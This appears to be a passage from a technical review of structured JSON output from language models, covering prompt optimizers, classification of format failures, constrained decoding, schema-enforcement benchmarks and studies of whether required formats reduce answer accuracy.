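AloLab counts a reply as a success only if it is both valid and correct. Many other prompt optimizers, programs that search for a better prompt, use a single score that may ignore the format. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) tested three of these optimizers: GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and tests before the main runs.

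Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the revisions to prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5. The most informative task was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The initial prompt specified "a single JSON object and nothing else", with valid citations, an answer of at most 20 words and a fixed reply for questions that couldn't be answered from the text. The optimizers received only one score, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference. The scoring program extracted the first JSON object anywhere in the reply, so replies lost no points for including a code fence or an introduction.

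These are the results when replies could be at most 200 tokens long:

| Prompt | Exact match | Whole reply is valid | No JSON object found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 19.3% | 9.6% | 0.7% |
| GEPA | 53.6% | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| MIPROv2 | 40.6% | 32.7% | 47.0% |
| TextGrad | 51.7% | 63.6% | 13.9% |

The optimized prompts produced more exact matches and more replies that were valid as a whole than the initial prompt did, but also many more replies in which the scoring program found no JSON object. Replies to the initial prompt failed the strict check mostly because Haiku added a code fence, which a program can remove. The optimized prompts made code fences less common, but they also led Haiku to write out its reasoning before the JSON. When the reasoning reached the 200-token limit, the reply ended before the object began. Across all versions of the experiment, all 1,629 replies without a JSON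 object were exactly 200 tokens long.

Under the preregistered rules, a reply with no JSON object also failed every content requirement. This made the model seem much worse at citing sources. Citation failures rose by 11 to 42 points, depending on the optimizer, but 98% of the new failures were replies with no JSON object. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens and ran the same prompts again, every reply contained a JSON object, citations were slightly better than with the initial prompt, and exact match reached 55% to 64%.

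Even with the higher limit, between 26% and 62% of replies had reasoning before the JSON, compared with 3% for the initial prompt. A strict parser would reject all of these. Yet the optimizers had rarely deleted the format instructions. The key phrase remained in 61 of 63 cases, counting the other requirements and a second question set. New intent instructions can therefore override an output template even when its wording is unchanged, and a developer who checks that the new prompt still contains "nothing else" would miss the problem.

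Han and Kim also tried giving zero points to any reply that broke a requirement. At the 200-token limit, GEPA's prompts produced strictly valid replies 74% of the time and TextGrad's 78%, but exact match fell by 6 and 14 points respectively. MIPROv2 kept the initial prompt every time. One difficulty was that the initial prompt scored close to zero under this rule because of Haiku's fences.

The reply-length explanation came after the preregistered analysis, but the second run at 1,024 tokens tests it directly. The findings are also limited to one target model and to optimizers that tried at most ten prompts per run. On SQuAD 2.0, where one short passage holds the answer, every reply contained a JSON object.

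### How Verma classifies failures

A valid-output rate shows how often replies fail but not what to change in the prompt. To find out what goes wrong, Verma collected 3,997 attempts from nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. Each task used three calls to answer a question from HotpotQA or FinanceBench, a set of questions about company finances. The calls identified the entities in the question, gathered facts about them and wrote an answer. Verma checked each reply with Pydantic, a Python library that validates data against declared types and limits.

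In all, 1,126 attempts failed. A program assigned each one to a single category by running these tests in order and stopping at the first match:

1. If the reply begins with triple backticks, the category is "code fence".
2. If at least 20 characters of other text come before the JSON, it is "text before the JSON".
3. If the reply is an object whose top-level names include at least two schema keywords, such as "properties" and "required", it is "copied schema".
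4. Otherwise, the category depends on the error that Pydantic reports. If there are several errors, the most frequent kind decides.

| Category | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text too long or too short | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier doesn't fit its pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Copied schema | 38 | 3.4% |
| Text before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the list | 8 | 0.7% |
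| Unparsable for another reason | 1 | 0.1% |

The identifiers were short names for people, places and other entities. They had to begin with a lowercase letter and be 3 to 31 characters long. One GPT-5.6 model wrote "888_7th_avenue" for a street address, which fails because it begins with a digit.

The order of the tests affects the counts. An earlier version of the program checked Pydantic's errors first and labelled copied schemas as "missing fields". A copied schema does lack the required fields, but that label would have led a developer to look for the wrong fault.

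Only Verma checked the categories by hand, and a second person might have defined them differently. His labels matched the program's in 140 of 144 cases when he could see the program's label, but in only 69 of 100 when he couldn't. Eighteen of those 31 disagreements give little reason to doubt the program, because they occurred when he couldn't tell by eye that a text was over its limit, which software can measure exactly.

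### Different models fail in different ways

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure | Share of the model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Copied schema | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Length | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier pattern | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier pattern | 85.7% |
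| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Length | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier pattern | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier pattern | 88.9% |

GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini failed at similar rates but need different fixes. GPT-4o copied the schema 29 times, always in the call that wrote the answer, and each of those calls succeeded on a retry. Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly because its text was slightly too long, and GPT-4o mini mostly because it had trouble with identifiers. A stronger ban on code fences would not have helped any of the three models.

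Newer models avoided some earlier faults but introduced new ones. GPT-4o copied the schema, but no GPT-5.6 model did so in more than a thousand attempts. Sonnet 4.6 never used a code fence in 502 attempts, while Sonnet 5 used one in 41 of 313. A developer with a strict parser would have seen a new kind of failure after switching from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

The difference between versions may partly reflect temperature, because Sonnet 4.6 ran at zero and Sonnet 5, which doesn't support that setting, ran at its default. Sonnet 4.6 also answered only HotpotQA questions. But Sonnet 5 used fences more on those questions than on the financial ones, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the difference.

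The task also changed the kinds of errors models made. Sonnet 5 failed on about 21% of attempts on both HotpotQA and FinanceBench. Code fences accounted for 81% of its 43 failures on HotpotQA but only 25% of its 24 failures on FinanceBench, where another 42% were length errors. These counts are small, and they are smaller still for the models with the lowest failure rates. Opus 4.8's breakdown is based on 13 failures.

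Haiku accounts for 878 of the 1,126 failures, so averages over all nine models mostly reflect its results. The overall failure rate is 28.2% with Haiku and 9.3% without it.

### Faults hidden by a code fence

The tests stop at the first match, so a reply counted under "code fence" began with one and may have other errors too. When Verma removed the fence from these 681 replies, 48.0% were valid. Of the other 354, 327 had a text of the wrong length, 26 had a bad identifier and one lacked a field.

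Removing fences would have fixed 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced replies but only 290 of Haiku's 640. On Haiku's first attempts, it would have fixed 144 of 166 replies that identified entities but only 21 of 166 that gathered facts.

More than half of all failed attempts had a length error. The category table lists 263 of these, and another 327 were hidden under fences, for a total of 590.

Suppose the help-desk company limits its summary field to 250 characters, and the model returns a 290-character summary inside a code fence. The parser stops at the first backtick, so the log records only invalid JSON. When the company removes the fences, the log starts to fill with length errors. This fix would appear to have caused the length errors, even though the summaries were already too long.

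Of the 1,101 retry messages that Verma's program sent back to the models, 354 likewise reported only that the JSON didn't parse, although the contents also broke the schema. Verma recommends removing the fence before validating, so that the messages can report schema errors too. He didn't test whether this would help the models correct them.

### Baseline, aggressive and few-shot prompts

Verma also tried two stronger versions of the format instructions on Haiku. The baseline forbids code fences in one short line. The aggressive prompt begins with "CRITICAL", repeats the ban in capitals, requires an opening brace as the first character and warns that the program will reject anything else. The few-shot prompt keeps the baseline's wording and adds two examples, one correct and the other wrong because it uses a code fence.

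These are the shares of all attempts, including retries, on HotpotQA questions:

| | Baseline | Aggressive | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1,066 | 189 | 176 |
| Failed | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Code fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Length error, counted only without a fence | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Length error, with or without a fence | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

The few-shot examples halved the fences but left Haiku's length errors about as common as before, as the last row shows. The length-error category rose from 14.4% to 22.7% because fences hid fewer of these errors. Out of every 100 attempts with the baseline, about 14 had a visible length error and 23 had a hidden one. With the few-shot prompt, about 23 had a visible error and 14 had a hidden one.

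Verma draws no conclusion about which prompt is best. The groups are very different in size, he ran the two stronger prompts after the baseline instead of alternating them, and he didn't pair the results by question.

Even so, the stronger prompts probably did reduce the fences. Each ran on 30 questions with three calls per question, or about 90 first attempts. The aggressive prompt produced only 64 fenced replies in total, so at least 26 first attempts had no fence. By the same reasoning, at least 45 had none with the few-shot prompt. With the baseline prompt, all of Haiku's first attempts had a fence on every day of testing and with both sets of questions, so a difference in the questions is unlikely to explain the drop.

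This improvement matters little for a program that already removes fences. Most of the remaining failures are text of the wrong length, and neither of the stronger prompts mentions length outside the schema.

### Changing the requirement instead of the wording

If a model keeps exceeding a length limit, the limit may be too low. Verma took 178 existing replies from Sonnet 4.6 and validated them again with higher limits, for example 1,200 characters for an answer instead of 400. Failures fell from 28 to 10, and all 18 length errors disappeared. Because the replies were identical, only the new limits can explain the change. In a new run with the higher limits, 7.4% of attempts failed, none because of length.

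Most of the original answers were only slightly too long. The nine over the limit had 417 to 500 characters. A company might therefore measure how much its model normally writes before setting a limit. It may still need a limit below that length, for instance if the text has to fit on a screen.

Relaxing one part of a requirement doesn't fix errors caused by another. Verma changed the identifier pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra to allow a leading digit but kept the maximum of 31 characters. Identifiers rejected for starting with a digit fell from four to none, while those that were too long rose from four to ten. These numbers are too small to show that length errors became more common. But Pydantic reports both faults as a pattern mismatch, so a developer could easily fix one and wonder why the errors continue. A separate length limit would give each fault its own message.

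The prompt omitted one of Verma's checks, which applied the identifier pattern to a list in the final answer. That check caused GPT-4o mini's only incomplete run, even though each error message named the required pattern. Four other rules linked one field to another, such as requiring a count to match the length of a list. The field descriptions stated these rules in words, and none of the 2,875 replies that reached those checks broke any of them.

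## Enforced schemas and their effect on valid-output rates

Better prompt wording makes format failures less likely, but the model can still produce any token at any point. With an enforced schema, software removes the tokens that would break the format before the model can pick one. In most tests this raises the valid-output rate, often to 100%. It works only for rules the software supports, and only if the reply finishes.

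### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running the model draws the next token from them. Constrained decoding adds a filter to this loop, which Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out as a short algorithm. In outline, the software does the following:

1. It compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which characters may follow which.
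2. Before each new token, it uses the reply so far to find its place in the grammar and lists the tokens that could come next.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It renormalizes, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again.
5. It samples a token, adds it to the reply and returns to step 2. The token that ends the reply becomes available only when the object is complete.

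If *m*(*t*) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability of token *t* is

*p*′(*t*) = *m*(*t*) *p*(*t*) / Σ *m*(*u*) *p*(*u*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the model is writing Dana's ticket and has reached the opening quotation mark of the priority field. To keep the arithmetic short, its vocabulary has only five tokens:

| Token | Model's probability | In the schema's list? | After step 3 | After step 4 |
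|---|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 0.50 | no | 0 | 0 |
| high | 0.30 | yes | 0.30 | 0.667 |
| medium | 0.10 | yes | 0.10 | 0.222 |
| low | 0.05 | yes | 0.05 | 0.111 |
| asap | 0.05 | no | 0 | 0 |

The permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.45, so the filter raises the probability of "high" from 0.30 to 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67. Without the filter, the most likely token is "urgent", which would make the record invalid.

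The filter doesn't change the relative odds of the permitted tokens. "High" is three times as likely as "medium" both before and after filtering.

The same step prevents code fences, since the first token has to open the object and backticks get a probability of zero. It also prevents GPT-4o from returning a copy of the schema, because the help desk's schema doesn't allow a field named "properties".

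Real vocabularies are far larger, and their tokens don't line up neatly with the grammar. One token may contain both a closing quotation mark and a comma, for example. Checking every token against the grammar takes time, and how much depends on the software. In tests by Geng and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B, a typical token took about 16 milliseconds without constraints. It took 30 to 47 milliseconds with a program called Outlines, which also needed several seconds to compile each schema. With another program, Guidance, it took only 6 to 9, because Guidance fills in text such as a field name without running the model when the grammar leaves just one option. More recently, Verma (2026) found in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that a JSON constraint in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

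### Why an enforced reply can still be invalid

Constrained decoding guarantees that the reply so far can always be completed into something the compiled grammar accepts, but the program may still not receive a valid record.

The grammar may leave out some of the schema's rules. JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas, has dozens of features, and software that doesn't support a feature must either reject schemas that use it or ignore the rule. Anthropic's service, for example, ignores limits on text length. Enforcing the schema there would have removed Claude Haiku 4.5's code fences in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* but left many of its replies too long.

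The reply may also reach its token limit before the object is complete. The filter keeps the model from ending too early, but it can't make the model finish within the limit, and a long list or a text field with no maximum length can use up the available tokens.

Other rules, such as the matching count in the same study, can't go into the schema. JSON Schema can make one field's rules depend on another field's value, but it can't compare a number with the length of a list or the sum of several prices.

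### Differences between implementations

To see how much of JSON Schema the available software supports, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real projects, including function definitions, configuration files and public code on GitHub. They tested four open programs, all running Llama 3.2 1B, and the services of OpenAI and Google, which run their own models. They generated one reply per schema at temperature zero. For the open programs, they counted a schema as failed if compiling it or generating the reply took more than 40 seconds.

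The table compares an easy group of schemas with a hard one. "Accepted" is the share of schemas that the software accepted without an error, and "valid" is the share of all schemas for which the reply was valid.

| Implementation | Function definitions, accepted | Function definitions, valid | Large GitHub schemas, accepted | Large GitHub schemas, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
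| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Google (Gemini) | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

The choice of software hardly matters for simple function definitions. For large schemas, even the best open program produced valid output less than half the time, though that was three times the rate of the prompt alone. Outlines failed mostly because it timed out. Lists with a minimum or maximum length could take it up to ten minutes.

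OpenAI rejected most of the large schemas, but every reply to the ones it accepted was valid. XGrammar, by contrast, had compile errors in only 3 of the 45 feature groups in the official JSON Schema test suite but let invalid data through in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 groups and let invalid data through in one. A developer finds out about a rejected schema on the first request, but may not find out that the software silently dropped a rule until an invalid record reaches the database.

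These results are from early 2025, and the software has probably improved since. The project that develops Guidance also publishes the benchmark, on which Guidance did best. Testing one reply per schema is lenient, because a reply may satisfy a rule by chance when the software doesn't enforce it.

### Measured gains

The cleanest comparison of prompted and enforced schemas comes from a hospital in Taiwan. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters edit 70 admission notes on a desktop computer. Each reply had to be a JSON object with four fields: the revised note and lists of changes, missing information and safety concerns. The researchers ran every note three times with the schema only in the prompt and three times with the schema also enforced.

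With the prompt alone, Mistral 7B returned valid output on the first attempt for 74.3% to 78.6% of the notes, depending on the run. Retrying helped little, and ten notes failed in all three runs even after a retry. The two Llama-based models returned valid output for 95.7% to 98.6%. With the schema enforced, all three models returned valid output for every note in every run.

Llama 3 8B gained more from enforcement than these figures show, because the researchers scored replies loosely, extracting the JSON from any surrounding text. All 210 of the model's valid replies to the plain prompt had other text before the object, so a strict parser would have rejected them all. Enforcement also removed that text.

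Mistral's low starting rate may be partly due to where its instructions were placed. Its chat template had no place for a system prompt, so the researchers put the instructions in the user message. When they did the same with Llama 3, invalid first attempts rose from 1.7% to 7.9%.

A valid object could still contain a poor edit. The prompt told the models not to delete clinical facts, yet with the schema enforced, the typical revised note kept only 33% to 70% of the original's numbers, depending on the model. No clinician reviewed the notes, so some of the omissions may be harmless.

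The study by Tenckhoff and colleagues is larger and also tests whether the prompt still matters once the schema is enforced. These are the totals for 22 open models on 995 emails each:

| Set-up | Completely correct | Failed outright |
|---|---|---|
| JSON mode, format not described in the prompt | 2,271 | 726 |
| Schema and example in the prompt | 7,791 | 1,597 |
| Schema and example in the prompt, plus JSON mode | 6,800 | 445 |
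| Enforced schema, format not described in the prompt | 6,129 | 135 |
| Enforced schema, plus schema and example in the prompt | 7,646 | 18 |

Adding schema enforcement to the full prompt cut outright failures from about 7% of replies to less than 0.1%. Most of the original failures came from small models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family, so a developer with a better model would gain less.

The number of valid replies rose, but the number of completely correct ones fell slightly, by 145. Wrong values and extra fields rose from 14,171 to 20,652, while missing fields and values fell from 2,879 to 1,169. Some increase in wrong values is expected, because a reply that fails outright has no values to count. But some models also gave fewer correct answers, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B, which went from 433 perfect records to 364.

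Separately, enforcing a schema might make answers worse. *Structured Output*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends that developers test for this before relying on a schema.

Describing the format in the prompt can help even when software enforces it, as the last two rows of the table show. Doing so added about 1,500 correct records and removed most of the remaining failures. The prompt also contained an example, so the description may not account for all of the improvement. The description may also matter less on a service like Anthropic's, which adds its own.

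### How many of the repaired replies are right

A reply that enforcement makes valid may still be wrong. Verma's book includes a test of this on tool calls, which are JSON objects that name a function for a program to run and give its arguments. The requests came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether the model chose the expected function and arguments. Each of the three models below ran five times on samples of 40 requests.

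| Model | Valid, no enforcement | Valid, enforced | Correct, no enforcement | Correct, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Qwen's valid-output rate rose by 15.5 points and its accuracy by 5.5 points. If the calls that were already valid stayed the same, about a third of the repaired calls were correct, compared with about 62% of the originally valid ones. The requests on which Qwen broke the format may therefore have been harder, so that it was also more likely to choose the wrong arguments. This is only an inference from the averages, because the book doesn't track individual requests.

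Enforcement made no difference for the other two models because their calls were already valid. A developer can easily check for this by measuring the valid-output rate before adding enforcement.

The book also measured how often each model correctly made no call when none of the available functions fit the request. Qwen did so 91.5% of the time and Mistral only 46%, although every call Mistral made in the main test was valid. A program that enforced the schema and ran every call Mistral returned would have acted on more than half of the requests that called for no action.

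### A case where enforcement lowered the pass rate

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, report one result in the opposite direction. In their benchmark, models extract facts into JSON from Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting recordings, all converted to text first. The main results use the prompt alone, but the researchers also repeated the 115 meeting transcripts for three models with the provider enforcing the schema.

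The pass rate in this table is the valid-output rate. Value accuracy is the share of individual values that exactly match the reference, and an invalid reply scores zero.

| Model | Pass rate, prompt only | Pass rate, enforced | Value accuracy, prompt only | Value accuracy, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
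| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

The published rates give more weight to complex schemas. Reversing that weighting gives the approximate number of failures among the 115 transcripts. GPT-5.4 failed on about 15 without enforcement and 22 with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on about 16 without enforcement and 5 with it.

Singh and colleagues don't explain the result for GPT-5.4. If the provider had fully enforced every schema and every reply had finished, all three models would have scored 100%. The failures must therefore come from the gaps described above or from how the researchers sent the requests.

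One possible explanation for the drop is truncation, since replies were limited to 2,048 tokens. GPT-5.4 passed 99.97% of the time on the short Wikipedia passages, even without enforcement. But the transcripts average more than 7,000 tokens and many of the questions require lists of decisions and tasks, so some replies may well have hit the limit. Truncation would explain the drop only if enforcement also made GPT-5.4's replies longer, and the published results don't include reply lengths.

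OpenAI's service may instead have rejected some of the schemas, as it did with most of the large ones in JSONSchemaBench. A rejected request returns no JSON, so rejections would lower the pass rate only when the schema was enforced, which fits the pattern without further assumptions. A third possibility is that the schema was sent but not strictly enforced. OpenAI's sample request includes a separate "strict" setting, and Singh and colleagues say only that they passed the schema to the provider.

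The difference of seven transcripts could also be due to chance, depending on how many went from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass. Interfaze, the company behind the benchmark, later published a longer ranking, the *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, which repeats the general claim that enforcement lowers the pass rate of some models. The published evidence for that claim is this one model's results on 115 transcripts.

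A developer who sees such a drop can look for the cause by logging why each reply ended and whether the service returned an error, then retrying the failed requests with a higher limit. When Han and Kim retried failed requests this way in their study of prompt optimizers, every missing JSON object appeared.

Enforcement seems to have affected value accuracy only by changing the pass rate. Dividing value accuracy by the pass rate gives the accuracy of valid replies alone. For GPT-5.4, this was 20.7% without enforcement and 21.4% with it. For the two Gemini models, it also changed by less than one percentage point.

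### Valid records with wrong values

Across the whole benchmark, all 21 models had a much higher pass rate than value accuracy. The gap ranged from 16 to 26 points. These are five of the models. Pass rate and value accuracy combine all three kinds of source, while the last column leaves out the meetings, where almost no reply had every value right:

| Model | Pass rate | Value accuracy | Every value right |
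|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| Schematron 8B | 98.7% | 73.1% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.5% | 66.7% | 36.2% |

Pass rate is a poor guide for choosing a model. Schematron had one of the highest pass rates and one of the lowest accuracies, while GLM-4.7 had the highest accuracy with an unremarkable pass rate. Newer models still show a gap between pass rate and accuracy. On Interfaze's leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5 has a pass rate of 98.4% but a value accuracy of 79.3%, and even the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reaches 82.0%.

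Some of the gap comes from strict scoring. If the reference is "December 1st", a reply of "First of December" counts as wrong, and so does a list with the right items in a different order. One published example requires a free-text explanation, which two correct replies would rarely word the same way.

Singh and colleagues also report a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words, and GPT-5.4 gets 86.9% on it. But this score can rate a real error above a harmless mismatch. In one meeting, the target market was "15 to 35 years" old and a model wrote "25 to 35". The benchmark's formula gives that error 0.57, but gives the harmless "First of December" only 0.40. The true share of wrong values isn't clear from either score.

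In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested four open models on a task where a wrong value has consequences: turning restaurant orders into JSON that a program could carry out. The menu had seven items, and each model handled 300 orders twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the schema also enforced. For 120 of the orders, the right response was to refuse or ask a question, because the customer wanted something that wasn't available or that conflicted with a stated allergy or diet.

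Li counted a reply as a semantic success only if the decision and every detail of the order were right. An unsafe acceptance means accepting an order that the restaurant shouldn't carry out.

| Model | Set-up | Schema-valid | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | prompt only | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| | enforced | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | prompt only | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
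| | enforced | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | prompt only | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| | enforced | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | prompt only | 91.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
| | enforced | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

With schemas enforced, every reply from every model was valid, but semantic success ranged from 2.0% to 81.3%. Llama's valid-output rate rose by 31 points, while its semantic success rose by only 4 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Its unsafe acceptances fell by more than chance would explain.

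Gemma's 2.0% partly reflects the scoring, since leaving out a default size was enough to fail an order. Its unsafe acceptances are harder to explain this way. Gemma made the right decision 61% of the time, while a program that accepted every order would have been right 60% of the time. Li's totals imply that Gemma accepted at least 117 of the 120 orders it should have refused or queried. One came from a customer who mentioned a peanut allergy and asked for satay noodles.

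Stronger models made subtler mistakes. When asked for two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", Qwen returned an order for two with avocado. The correct order has two separate entries in the list, but a single entry with a quantity of two also fits the schema.

Li wrote the orders from templates and tried only one prompt, so the rates don't predict how often a real restaurant would get a bad order. Li recommends enforcing the schema, then checking each order in code against the menu and the safety rules, and asking the customer when a check fails. The help desk could check its tickets similarly, for instance by looking up the sender in the staff directory. Its rule about same-day deadlines would be harder to check, because the deadline appears only in the text of Dana's email.

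## Whether format requirements make answers less accurate

In tests by Tenckhoff and colleagues, adding schema enforcement to a full prompt removed nearly all outright failures but slightly reduced the number of completely correct records. Researchers have argued since 2024 over whether requiring a format makes answers worse. They disagree partly because some compare JSON with free-form answers, while others compare enforced JSON with JSON that the prompt only asks for.

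### The 2024 study and a reply from industry

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were school mathematics, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. One classification task asked for a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases. These are some of the accuracy figures:

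| Model and task | Free-form | Schema in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, last letters | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, last letters | 70.1% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, last letters | 65.4% | 77.0% | 0.7% |
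| Gemini 1.5 Flash, diagnosis | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that strict formats harm reasoning but can help classification, where they narrow the choice of answers.

Field order explains at least one of the largest losses in accuracy. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every JSON-mode reply. JSON mode didn't prevent this order. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it.

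Invalid replies may explain why Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy in mathematics fell from 86.5% to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. About 60% of its JSON replies to that task couldn't be parsed. When the prompt asked for JSON without a schema, the model scored 87.0%.

The losses were much smaller in a later test of GPT-4o mini with a provider-enforced schema. With the schema, the model scored 91.7% in mathematics, compared with 94.6% in free form. On the last-letters task, it scored higher with the schema (86.1%) than in free form (83.1%).

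*Say What You Mean* disputed the main findings. Kurt wrote it for .txt (also written dottxt), which makes constrained-decoding software. He found that a JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or give a schema, while the free-form prompt described its expected answer format exactly.

Kurt also objected to the scoring. Tam and colleagues used a second language model to extract the answers, so the scores did not reflect the difficulty a real program would have in finding answers in free-form replies. In one set of recorded free-form replies, a simple text pattern found correct answers in 35%, the second model in 57% and a broader set of patterns in 61%.

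He then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts:

| Task | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77% | 78% |
| Last letters | 73% | 77% |
| Swapped objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt's criticism of the prompt is convincing, and his rerun shows that enforced JSON can work well on these tasks, but not that enforcement improves accuracy in general. He tested one model, and the four-point gain on last letters is six questions out of 150. His "not enforced" score for that task also comes from a prompt that asked for JSON, so it can't be used to compare JSON with free-form answers. His company has an obvious interest in the result, although he published the code.

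### Separating the request from the enforcement

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, split the possible loss of accuracy into two parts. They gave each model the same questions with no format requirement, with a format requested in the prompt, and with that same prompt plus constrained decoding. The drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second is the effect of requesting a format, and any further drop in the third is the effect of enforcing it.

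The main tests used six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The questions came from MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). Correct answers counted even if the format was invalid, so the scores measure only content accuracy.

| Set-up | Valid format | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | not applicable | 61.5% |
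| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points but raised the valid-output rate by 36.5 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that better decoding software can't solve most of the problem, because most of the accuracy loss occurs before the software blocks any tokens.

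Enforcement reduced accuracy by more than the overall average for JSON on MATH-500, the case that matters most to many developers. The six models lost an average of 6.6 points when the prompt asked for JSON and another 4.3 when software enforced it. SmolLM3 3B lost 11.9 points from the prompt and another 10.9 from enforcement.

Scoring also affects these figures. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with an answer-extraction program, which missed many correct answers inside format markup. When they switched to a language-model judge, the measured loss fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points, averaged over their models and formats. This supports Hua and colleagues' objection that rigid scoring exaggerates the effects of format, but a loss remained after the scoring was fixed.

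Accuracy may drop because models write less when they have to use a format. In 71% of the comparisons, the formatted reply was shorter than the free-form one, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most, in either direction. All the formats had a place for reasoning before the answer, so the models could have written more but usually didn't.

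Models gave wrong answers in a required format to about a quarter of the questions they had answered correctly in free form. Some of those changes are probably random, because each question was asked only once per set-up at a temperature of 1.0. A second free-form run would also have changed some answers.

The loss also appeared on tasks without a single right answer. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a language-model judge scored the quality of their responses 5 to 16 points lower. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the LaTeX commands alone don't explain the drop.

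### Three remedies

Better format instructions didn't recover most of the loss. Lee and colleagues tried showing the grammar, giving examples and doing both.

Splitting the work into two calls was more effective. In the first call, the model answers the question in free form, and in the second, it puts the answer into the required format. Compared with a single call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly reduced it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points, but the two calls used about twice as many tokens.

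Some two-call scores were higher than the free-form baseline. For example, Qwen3 8B scored 7 points higher on GPQA. Reformatting an answer can't make it more accurate, so something else must explain part of the benefit. The second call included the question again, which gave the model a chance to correct its first answer.

The third remedy was to turn on the model's reasoning mode, in which it works through the problem before starting its visible reply. Accuracy rose significantly in 43 of the 72 combinations and fell in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Extra reasoning would probably help with such questions in any format, so a fairer test compares formatted and free-form replies when both use reasoning. Without reasoning, formatting lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 5, 8 and 11 points on the three question sets; with reasoning, it raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Reasoning didn't remove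 the loss in writing quality.

### Small models that return valid but wrong answers

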